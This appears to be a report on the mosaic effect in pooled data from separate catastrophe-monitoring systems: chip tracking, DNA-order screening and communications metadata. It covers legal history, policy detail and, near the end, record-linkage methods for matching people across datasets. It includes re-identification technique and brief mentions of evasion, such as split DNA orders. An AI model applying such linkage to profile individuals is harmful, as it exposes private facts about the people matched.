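# The mosaic effect in pooled data from separate catastrophe-monitoring systems

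## What the mosaic effect is and why catastrophe monitoring is divided

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of data that each reveal little are combined and reveal something sensitive. One way to catch an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI project early, without watching everybody, is to build several narrow systems that each collect a single kind of data. Because of the mosaic effect, this narrowness may not protect anyone if someone later combines the systems' records.

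Suppose three offices each hold one record that concerns the same biologist. The first office tracks the location of advanced AI chips, and its record gives the address where she moved her laboratory's server in March. The second screens orders for synthetic DNA, and its record shows that a customer at that address bought fragments of the gene behind Huntington's disease, an order that would not concern a biosecurity officer. The third keeps communications metadata (who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said), and its record lists one afternoon's calls from a phone at that address: a neurology clinic, then her brother. Each record is unremarkable on its own, but someone who reads all three learns where she works now, when she is there and whom she turns to, and can reasonably guess that a fatal inherited disease runs in her family. The guess might be wrong,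 since she may simply study the disease. Whether or not it is right, no office had the authority to look for this information about her.

A monitoring stream is the set of records that one system collects under its own authority. Pooling means making several streams available to one reader, human or machine.

The term is now used well beyond spying. A glossary entry, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Mosaic effect*, applies it to anonymised data, which can become re-identifiable once enough similar or complementary datasets are public. The US budget office used the term in its 2013 open data policy, as *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) notes, and the government urged agencies to analyse the risk, which is also called "jigsaw identification". *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), on AI agents that assemble profiles from harmless public posts, points out that the finished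 profile does not exist in any single source. Likewise, an inspector could audit each of the three offices in the example without finding the disease.

### From intelligence analysis to freedom-of-information law

The idea began as a way to think about intelligence data, and *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012) follows its move from there into the courts. An early landmark is an opinion by Circuit Judge Robb (1978), in *Halkin v. Helms*. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the agency to say whether it had. Robb held that even a yes or no would give too much away. A foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare the confirmed names with the others and work out which circuits the NSA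 was monitoring. Intelligence work, in Robb's image, is closer to building a mosaic than to cloak-and-dagger business. (There is some irony in the setting. The NSA had been scanning messages for the names of about 1,200 Americans, which the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and others had all fed into its watchlists.)

*Halkin* concerned the state secrets privilege, but the argument came to be used mainly in cases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request federal records, subject to exemptions. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, compared an item of intelligence to a jigsaw piece that helps to place other pieces even when it has no obvious importance itself. William Webster, then director of the FBI, quoted that line in a 1982 article, which the same court describes in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*.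 Webster worried that a patient requester could collect individually harmless documents over time, combine them with personal knowledge, and identify an informant. The FBI had tested this under the name Operation Mosaic.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted mosaic reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned whether the CIA had to name the institutions that did research for MKULTRA, a Cold War programme on brainwashing and behaviour control. The Court ruled that it did not, because an informed observer could often deduce the researcher from the institution. The CIA's director could therefore withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might lead someone to a source. As another example of such information, the justices gave the mere fact that the agency subscribes to an obscure Eastern European technical journal.

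Agencies still argue this way. In a lawsuit by the Cato Institute, a think tank, the FBI official Napier (2026), in *Declaration of Amie Marie Napier*, defended withholding intelligence file numbers. Each number encodes the office that opened the file, the type of investigation and a place in a sequence. Anyone who finds the same number on several released pages can link those pages and begin to see "a partial mosaic" of the activity. The number is trivial by itself but does harm by linking other information, as a shared address did in the biologist's case.

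David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the doctrine in 2005. His abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, calls the theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways that invite abuse. A requester has nothing definite to rebut, because the danger comes from an unknown adversary who holds unknown other pieces of information. After the September 2001 attacks, a federal appeals court let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public, on an argument that nothing about the content of a hearing could disprove. As Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts, the judges reasoned that information presented at a hearing could help terrorists, and that missing information could also help them by revealing what investigators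 had not yet found.

Interviewed for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen knew of only one FOIA case in which a mosaic claim had failed. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could carry out without promptly telling the target. The court did its own analysis instead of deferring to the government, found the feared inference too weak, and ordered the figures released.

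Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, makes what seems the most useful distinction: the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world but controversial as a justification for withholding records, silencing people, or collecting what citizens would otherwise keep private. It can justify endless collection, because any further scrap may turn out to matter. Just Security argues that if harmless items add up when an agency wants secrecy, they also add up when an agency gathers them about a person, and some American judges have drawn on that reasoning in deciding what counts as a search. But "Combined, this data could reveal anything" is as weak an argument from a civil liberties lawyer as it is from the FBI. Anyone making a serious claim has to specify which records, joined by what, would reveal which fact.

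### Can a pile of unclassified facts be secret?

Classification law has a rule that is close to that standard. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items on two conditions. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not otherwise reveal it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) quotes the same two conditions from the earlier order then in force and treats them as official recognition of the "mosaic" or "compilation" approach.

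Some classification specialists disagree. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, written at a US nuclear site under an earlier order, argued that a compilation should be unclassified if every item in it is truly unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary can collect the same public items, Quist reasoned, so classifying the compilation costs money, protects nothing and makes other classification markings less credible. Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, so the total damage from releasing any number of them is also zero.

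The arithmetic assumes that damage adds up item by item, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the secret *S* is either yes or no, with equal probability. One office holds *A*, the result of a fair coin toss. Another holds *B*, which records whether the coin matches the secret, counting heads as yes and tails as no. Either record alone leaves the odds on *S* at fifty-fifty, but the two together determine *S*. In the notation of information theory, where *I* measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, *I*(*S*; *A*) = 0 and *I*(*S*; *B*) = 0, but *I*(*S*; *A*, *B*) = 1.

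Quist has a good answer to this, the keystone principle, which requires at least one piece of any divided secret to stay classified. If a compilation reveals a secret, then one of its parts was wrongly left unclassified. The principle works in the coin example, where classifying either record protects *S*. It is harder to apply when many combinations reveal the same secret, because each combination must contain a classified piece. Quist's practical objection carries less weight for monitoring streams, though, because it assumes that an adversary can easily get the pieces. A chip registry or a metadata archive is not publicly available, so keeping such records apart can help.

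### Two ways for records to add up

Database security has more exact terms for this. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011), a cryptography paper, separates two forms of aggregation. In cardinal aggregation, a collection of similar records becomes sensitive because it is large. The standard example is the CIA's telephone directory, which is secret as a whole although a single entry matters little. FBI search slips, the worksheets that staff produce while looking for records, seem to be another example. Lawfare reported that a federal judge in 2017 let the FBI withhold them case by case where a savvy requester could assemble a mosaic from them.

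Inference aggregation joins different kinds of record about one subject. The paper imagines two military databases that both use service numbers. The personnel database lists a certain number as a CF-18 fighter pilot, and the medical database lists the same number as four months pregnant. Neither fact has any bearing on the readiness of her unit. The two together tell an adversary that the unit has a fighter pilot who cannot currently fly combat missions. (The distinction has a long pedigree. A 1959 bulletin of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Quist quotes, already warned that harmless-looking data could give secrets away either through association or by revealing a significant quantity.)

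Inference aggregation is the bigger worry for divided catastrophe monitoring. Cardinal aggregation can happen inside a single stream, and the people who authorise that stream can foresee what kind of record will accumulate and limit how much the office keeps and for how long. It can still be harmful, since years of one person's communications metadata would be revealing on their own. But nobody has the job of considering the joined record. *Double Blind Comparisons* observes that each database's owner may have examined its contents and found them mild, while probably nobody has ever analysed the sensitivity of the combination. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three streams can combine in four ways (three pairs and one triple), and ten streams can combine in 1,013.

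### Why divide the watching at all

The best-known argument for large-scale monitoring is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that finds it. In one thought experiment, he asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states have only a limited ability to stop crimes before they happen, global governance is weak, and human motives vary widely enough that a few people would use such a weapon. Even if only one person in ten million would use it, that is about 800 people worldwide.

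On this argument, stabilising such a world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that lets others monitor them around the clock. The panopticon is hypothetical, and the argument is conditional, since it does not claim that a black ball exists. Critics doubt that many people want a catastrophe, or would rather find the dangerous technologies early and reduce the number of people inclined to misuse them. Even so, someone who thinks the hypothesis has only a modest chance of being true has a reason to want some monitoring. They also have a reason to fear general monitoring, because whoever controls it can use it on rivals and dissidents as easily as on terrorists.

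One response is to put limits on the guardian. In 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful yet limited AI that would keep things under control while humanity worked out how to build something better. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, the proposed limits include handing over control at a predetermined time and letting humans prompt it to reinterpret its goals. These limits restrict the system's goals and how long it holds power, but not what it can observe, and Goertzel's later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* gives it "surveillance powers". The same wiki entry reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a fully friendly AI.

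Dividing the work goes a step further by limiting what each system monitors. One system tracks AI chips, another checks DNA orders, and a third handles communications metadata, so none has a view of anyone's whole life. A narrow system is presumably easier to build and inspect than a Nanny. It is also easier to defend in public, because its operators can say exactly what it collects and why.

The mosaic effect undermines this divided design. The public is promised that nobody will watch people's lives, but the designers only set limits on each office separately. Every office can follow its own rules while the combined data streams still allow the general surveillance that the design was meant to prevent. This can happen without any operator breaking into a system, as long as one reader has access to all the streams.

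Never combining the streams is also risky, because a plotter can use the gaps. Someone who wants a dangerous stretch of DNA can place a split order, dividing the purchase among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole, then rent computing power under a company's name and contact an accomplice from a new phone. Each office again holds one unremarkable record. In the coin example, *S* could stand for a planned attack instead of a family illness, and the two records would look the same either way. *Double Blind Comparisons* describes the problem from the agencies' side. At large public events, each agency on a joint security team may hold a file on the same person, but privacy and security rules stop them from simply joining their databases to find out whether that person is a threat. Governments have created institutions to address this difficulty before. After Pearl Harbor, Congress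 set up the CIA in part "to correlate and evaluate intelligence", as the Supreme Court recalled in *Sims*.

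## What chip tracking, DNA order screening and communications metadata each record

In the biologist's case, every office held a record with the same address. Real monitoring records are harder to match. The United States is a good example because it has, or is close to having, all three data streams. Congress is negotiating a chip-tracking law, the government issued rules on DNA orders in November 2026, and American agencies have collected communications metadata for decades. Private companies would hold most of the chip and DNA data and pass only part of it to the government, which could pool only that part unless the companies shared more.

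### Chips

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 such chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. It can consult the export paperwork, which gives the buyer, the destination and the date, and which exporters must keep for five years. But it has "no reliable way" to know where the chips go next, as the policy researcher Tao Burga put it in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location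 Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Location verification is meant to check whether a chip is still where the paperwork puts it. The method that has attracted most interest is ping-based. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied and not some other machine. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

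*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance from server to chip, *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometres away, however good its connection. With several servers, each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

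A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore rates the method as harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. The guarantee depends on the chip's secret key, because anyone who copied the key could reply from somewhere else. Signals in real networks take detours and move more slowly through glass fibre, so the calculated maximum distance is usually well above the true distance. The institute estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and suggests combining it with a central registry of chips.

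CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a comparison of chip-tracking methods in October 2026. They reviewed five types of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes pings, GPS and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise says in Tavenner's interview that only physical inspections and pings met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to model what each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

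That result is strong evidence about which method to buy, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling it would stop. Feldgoise calls the amount of deterrence unknowable and warns that pings have serious limitations. CSET recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious readings.

Even a perfect location reading does not identify who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which would produce the same reading whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Pings alone would also not reveal the biologist's street address, because they are precise only to about 50 miles, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the proposed law by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. The address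 would have to come from the export paperwork, a registry or an inspection.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify that their exported chips remain in approved locations. In the design that the CAIS Action Fund describes, the companies receive and keep the location data and notify the government only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so agencies get no live feed. The verification software would have no access to what a chip computes, and the bill would not require a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. Data centres without an outside connection could use on-site audits or certifications instead of location pings.

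The advocates add that chip operators already log each processor's power consumption and temperature, and that power patterns can reveal when a company is training a model. They offer this as reassurance because location seems mild by comparison, which is a fair point about what the bill adds. But it also raises a concern about pooling, because the company with the location data also holds this more revealing data.

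In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association and the leading designer of AI chips, was apparently more confident in private. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

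The bill has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By July, senior senators were adding it to a package of amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Negotiations were still going on when Rehman (2026) examined the committee's text on 18 November in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and final wording was expected in December. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the tracking. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that it calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive. This seems to be a real gap where inspections are the only check.

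A different rule, which BIS issued on 19 November 2026, already makes data centres check who their customers are. It covers remote access, in which a company rents computing power over the internet without having the chips itself. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small number for a modern data centre.

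To comply with this rule, a data centre has to find out where each large customer has its headquarters, who ultimately owns it and how much capacity it uses. Linked data centres count together, so an operator may have to add up the capacity used by one group of customers across several sites. Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so an initial customer check may not be enough.

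The rule mainly gives companies a reason to know these things. The licensing system described in the alert places no standing obligation on data centres to send the government a list of customers, but it does require reports from exporters who use an exemption for American-owned buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required recipients of certain chips in China to run "know your customer" checks on remote users. Data centres will probably accumulate ownership records that the government sees when it considers a licence or investigates.

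### DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA receive orders as sequences written in the four letters of the genetic code, then post the molecules to customers. Many have long screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which makes screening mandatory for part of the market. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from government-approved suppliers. They must also use approved suppliers for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days.

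An approved supplier verifies the customer's identity and compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Screening applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a DNA sequence. If an order looks dangerous and the supplier cannot establish a legitimate use, it reports the order to federal authorities. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years.

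The record therefore holds the customer's name and institution, a delivery address, a date and the sequence. The sequence shows what a laboratory is working on, sometimes years before the laboratory publishes anything. The biologist's order would raise no flag, so under this design the government would never receive it, but the supplier would presumably still have it on file eight years later.

Each supplier holds records of its own customers only, so the data sits in separate private archives, and the government receives only the small number of orders that are flagged. This separation protects ordinary buyers but is also the policy's best-known weakness. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that a bioterrorist could get around the policy by splitting an order into many short fragments. This report later covers proposals for detecting split orders without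 merging the archives, along with other ways to raise a joint alert.

The policy has other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only within the United States, and that people can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic sequence. She also worries about benchtop machines already in use, since the policy covers new ones and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the old. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to make the system work, will get enough money to do it quickly. 王 reports that Endy still welcomes the move from voluntary screening to screening that someone has to verify. None of these records can show what a customer intends. A vaccine developer and an attacker may have reason to order the same sequence, so checking the customer's identity matters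 as much as comparing sequences.

The biggest gap is that companies and scientists who don't take federal money can still buy from unapproved suppliers. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen all their customers alike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close the gap by statute and that the text to do so already exists. Two bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. They broadly aim to make screening a legal duty for companies that sell DNA, whoever the buyer is.

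Such a law would catch more, but it would also put start-ups, hobbyists and foreign customers of American suppliers into the same kind of long-lived record. It might also affect screening outside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that suppliers elsewhere may adopt American rules to sell to American buyers.

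### Communications metadata

Communications metadata, the third stream, has the longest history, and for some years telephone companies handed it over without filtering it first. After the September 2001 attacks the NSA began to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that supervises intelligence collection inside the United States, authorized this collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned the details in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders. It required part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over, every day, the records of all its customers' calls within the United States or between the United States and abroad.

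Each record listed the calling and receiving numbers, the time and duration of the call, and codes that identified the handset and the subscriber's SIM card. The order excluded the content of calls and subscribers' names, addresses and financial details. The NSA kept the records for five years and allowed trained analysts to query them from a suspicious number, under limits covered in the later discussion of compartments. An analyst could follow the calls outward in "hops". The first hop included everyone who had been in contact with the suspicious number, and the second included everyone in contact with those people. The government originally allowed three hops, then reduced the limit to two so that searches would include fewer people (Stanford News, 2016).

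Leaving out names gave limited privacy protection because telephone numbers are easy to link to other records. The FBI could identify a subscriber with a separate request, and anyone could look up a business in a directory.

Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. Under the replacement, telephone companies kept the records and gave the NSA only those within two hops of a number that the court had approved. That was closer to the design of the Chip Security Act, with the full archive in private hands, though the companies could still have to hand over very large numbers of records. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, records how it finished. The NSA suspended the replacement in August 2019 and deleted the call records it had acquired, and the legal authority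 expired in March 2020. (Whether any of this collection caught terrorists is a question for the later section on the costs of separation.)

The government can still get metadata in several ways, none of which allows bulk collection of everyone's records. It can use a pen register with an order from the surveillance court. This captures the numbers, dates and lengths of calls to and from a specified telephone, or the equivalent routing data for email. In 2025 the government obtained one such order, against one target, and collected 19,484 unique identifiers (telephone numbers and email addresses). It can also ask the court for an order for business records. Three of these orders in 2025, with three targets, yielded 268,369 identifiers.

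Those numbers include identifiers for everyone who was in contact with a target, and one person can have several identifiers, so they are not counts of people. But a power that Congress wrote to prevent bulk collection produced about 89,000 identifiers per target. Part of the explanation may be in the Department of Justice's annual letter to Congress (2026). An order must rest on a "specific selection term", which can be an address. In two of the three applications, the term did not identify an individual, an account or a personal device.

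For investigations that began after 15 March 2020 and don't concern earlier offences, the business-records power now covers only transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. ODNI identified no orders under these narrower rules, so the three from 2025 relied on an exception for older cases.

The FBI relies far more on national security letters, which do not need a judge's approval. An FBI official can use one to demand subscriber details and call records that are relevant to a pending national security investigation, and other letters cover bank and credit records. According to the Department of Justice, in 2025 the FBI made 7,519 requests about 1,962 Americans and other US persons, and 14,004 requests about 3,819 foreigners. Another 7,680 requests, about 1,690 people, sought only subscriber information. These subscriber-only requests are the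 most relevant to the mosaic effect because they link a phone number to a name.

Agencies can also buy some data, such as the location history of mobile phones, from commercial brokers without a court order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) lists the tax authority, the Border Patrol and the FBI among the buyers.

The most productive authority, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), has formally lapsed. It allowed agencies to make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including metadata, without a separate court order for each target. The number of targets reached 349,823 in 2025. On 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) confirms that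 all of FISA's Title VII, which contains Section 702, expired on 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reported that this was the first lapse since Congress created the programme in 2008.

Collection continued, however. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says they expire on 17 March 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation says that until then the government cannot issue new directives to companies or add new targets. The bar on new targets is less clear in the Congressional Research Service's account, which says Title VII's own rules continue to govern the surviving certification. Once the certification expires, the government will generally have to get a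 court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The powers for pen registers, business records and national security letters remain because they are not part of Title VII.

By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The same bill may also carry the Chip Security Act, so one vote could settle the authority for much of both chip tracking and communications metadata collection.

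*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John C. Mitchell, *PNAS*, 2016) tested how much metadata reveals on its own. The study's 823 volunteers installed an app that copied the call and text logs from their Android phones. The logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content. Automated searches of free public listings found names for roughly a third of a random sample of the telephone numbers. Manual searches and an inexpensive commercial service identified about four in five of a smaller sample.

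The researchers inferred intimate facts about some volunteers. One volunteer had a long call from a cardiology practice, spoke briefly to a medical laboratory, took short calls from a pharmacy and called the hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder and confirmed it from public information. They inferred and confirmed in the same way that another volunteer owned a semi-automatic rifle. They also estimated that a two-hop search from a single telephone number could reach about 25,000 people. Mutchler told Stanford News that a shorter time window would lower the figure.

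The volunteers chose to take part and all used Android, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. The medical and firearm cases are examples, too, and give no rate at which such guesses succeed. Still, the study is awkward for the idea that a narrow stream is a harmless one. Metadata needed no help from chip records or DNA orders to expose a heart condition. (It did need a telephone directory, which makes even this a small case of the mosaic effect.)

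Metadata cannot show who was holding the telephone or why they called. Some services also keep very little of it. When the encrypted messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* recounts. Encryption alone does not prevent a provider from logging who connected and when.

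### The fields they share

The streams can be linked mostly through ordinary administrative records, such as the buyer named on an export form, the delivery address on a parcel or the subscriber registered to a phone number. Data specific to one stream, such as a signal's travel time, a DNA sequence or the length of a call, is of little use for this. The table lists the fields each stream would normally contain, including some that companies keep for business reasons but have no legal duty to collect.

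| Field | Chip tracking | DNA order screening | Communications metadata | Shared by two or more streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sometimes, as a contact on export papers | Yes, the customer | Through a separate request for subscriber details | **Yes** |
| Organisation | Yes, the buyer; also the parent company of large remote users | Yes, the customer's institution | When the subscriber is a business | **Yes** |
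| Address | Yes, the approved destination; pings alone give an area | Yes, for delivery | Through a separate request for subscriber details | **Yes** |
| Date | Yes, of export and of each location check | Yes, of the order | Yes, with the time of each communication | **Yes** |
| Network address | Usually, from the connection that carries the ping | Possibly, in the supplier's website logs | Yes, for internet communications | **Yes** |
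| Telephone number or email address | Usually, as contact details | Usually, as contact details | Yes | **Yes** |
| Chip identifier | Yes | No | No | No |
| DNA sequence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Other party to a call, and its length | No | No | Yes | No |

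## How records from separate systems are matched to one person

The easiest way to match records from two systems is to use a field that identifies one person, such as a mobile number that appears on both a DNA order and a call record. Often the records share no such field. The customer may have given her laboratory's switchboard number, or the two systems may spell her name differently. An analyst then needs record linkage, which means deciding from imperfect evidence whether records in two datasets concern the same person or organisation.

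*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the field to a 1946 paper by Dunn, who wrote that everyone creates a "Book of Life" and that record linkage assembles its pages. Dunn saw this as a logistical problem that a birth certificate number and a central index would solve. When archives share no such number, their records have to be matched statistically.

### How much information it takes

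Answering a question that has two equally common answers halves the number of people a record could belong to and supplies one bit of information. Singling out one person among *N* therefore takes log₂(*N*) bits, or about 28 bits for the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of the population supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits of identifying information. Someone's sex supplies about one bit, and a birthday without the year about 8.5. Unusual facts supply more. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes a Chicago ZIP code (a US postcode) that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Fewer than 12 people under 65 lived there, so a hospital record for a man in his thirties from there would come close to identifying him.

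Fields like these are quasi-identifiers, which don't name anyone but narrow down who the record is about. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, adds up the bits for ZIP code, sex and full date of birth and gets 29.7, slightly more than the 28 or so needed to single out one person in the US. The sum assumes that the three fields are independent, and it is only an average, so some people still share all three values with someone else.

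Sweeney used 1990 census tables, which gave the number of residents of each age group in each ZIP code, to estimate how many people in the United States shared their combination of ZIP code, date of birth and sex with no one else. She found that 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, probably had a unique combination. The estimate fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% when she used the county.

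The famous 87% estimate is probably too high. Golle repeated the analysis with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Hayes (2014) shows that a rough calculation also gives 87% if it assumes people are spread evenly across ages and ZIP codes. In reality, people are concentrated in some age groups and areas, where individuals are harder to single out.

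### The Fellegi–Sunter method

Counting bits works when every field is correct, but real records contain typing errors, old addresses and nicknames. A useful method has to allow for differences between records of the same person and for similarities between records of different people. Newcombe and colleagues built the first automatic version in 1959, to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The records contained surnames, initials, birthplaces and some ages, none of them wholly reliable. The program processed ten records a minute. According to Binette and Steorts, it found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

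Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter put the approach on a mathematical footing in 1969. Their method has five steps:

1. Compare the two records field by field and note which fields agree.
2. For each field, take *m*, the probability that it agrees if the records belong to the same person, and *u*, the probability that it agrees if they belong to different people.
3. For each field that agrees, calculate the ratio *m*/*u*. For each field that disagrees, calculate (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*) instead. Multiply all the ratios together.
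4. Multiply the result by the prior odds, which are the odds that the two records match before anyone has compared a field.
5. Compare the final odds with two thresholds. Link the pair if the odds exceed the upper one, reject it if they fall below the lower one, and give the pairs in between to a person to check.

Odds convert to a probability by the formula odds / (1 + odds). For example, the tutorial *m and u values* starts from odds of 1 to 120. Agreement on month of birth is 12 times as likely for a true match as for a coincidence, so if the months agree, the odds improve to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

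The UK Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. If clerks record dates of birth accurately enough that they agree in 98% of record pairs belonging to the same person, *m* is 0.98. Among people whose ages span 30 years, about one pair of strangers in 10,000 shares a date of birth, so *u* is 0.0001. Agreement on date of birth therefore multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 9,800, while agreement on sex only doubles them.

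Expectation maximisation can estimate these probabilities without thousands of hand-labelled pairs. It starts with guessed values of *m* and *u*, uses them to estimate which pairs match, recalculates *m* and *u* from those estimates, and repeats until the values settle. To reduce the number of comparisons, the software can also use blocking, which compares only records that agree on something basic, such as year of birth. Without blocking, matching two lists of a million people each would take a trillion comparisons.

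Governments routinely use this method. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes Splink, free software that the ministry built to link records of the same person across the courts, prisons and probation service of England and Wales. The software mainly compares names, dates of birth, addresses and sentence dates, though the ministry also uses height and weight to find duplicate prisoner records. The matching is usually automatic. In a pilot in Essex, the software finds the police identification numbers of people on probation, and the ministry sends those numbers to the police every day to check whether any of those people have been arrested.

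### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the office that screens DNA orders wants to know which phone belongs to the biologist. Her order gives her laboratory as the delivery address and her home as the billing address. A metadata archive has call records for a million phones, which show the area each call was made from but no names. If exactly one of the phones is hers, the prior odds that any particular phone is hers are 1 to 999,999, or about 0.000001 to 1.

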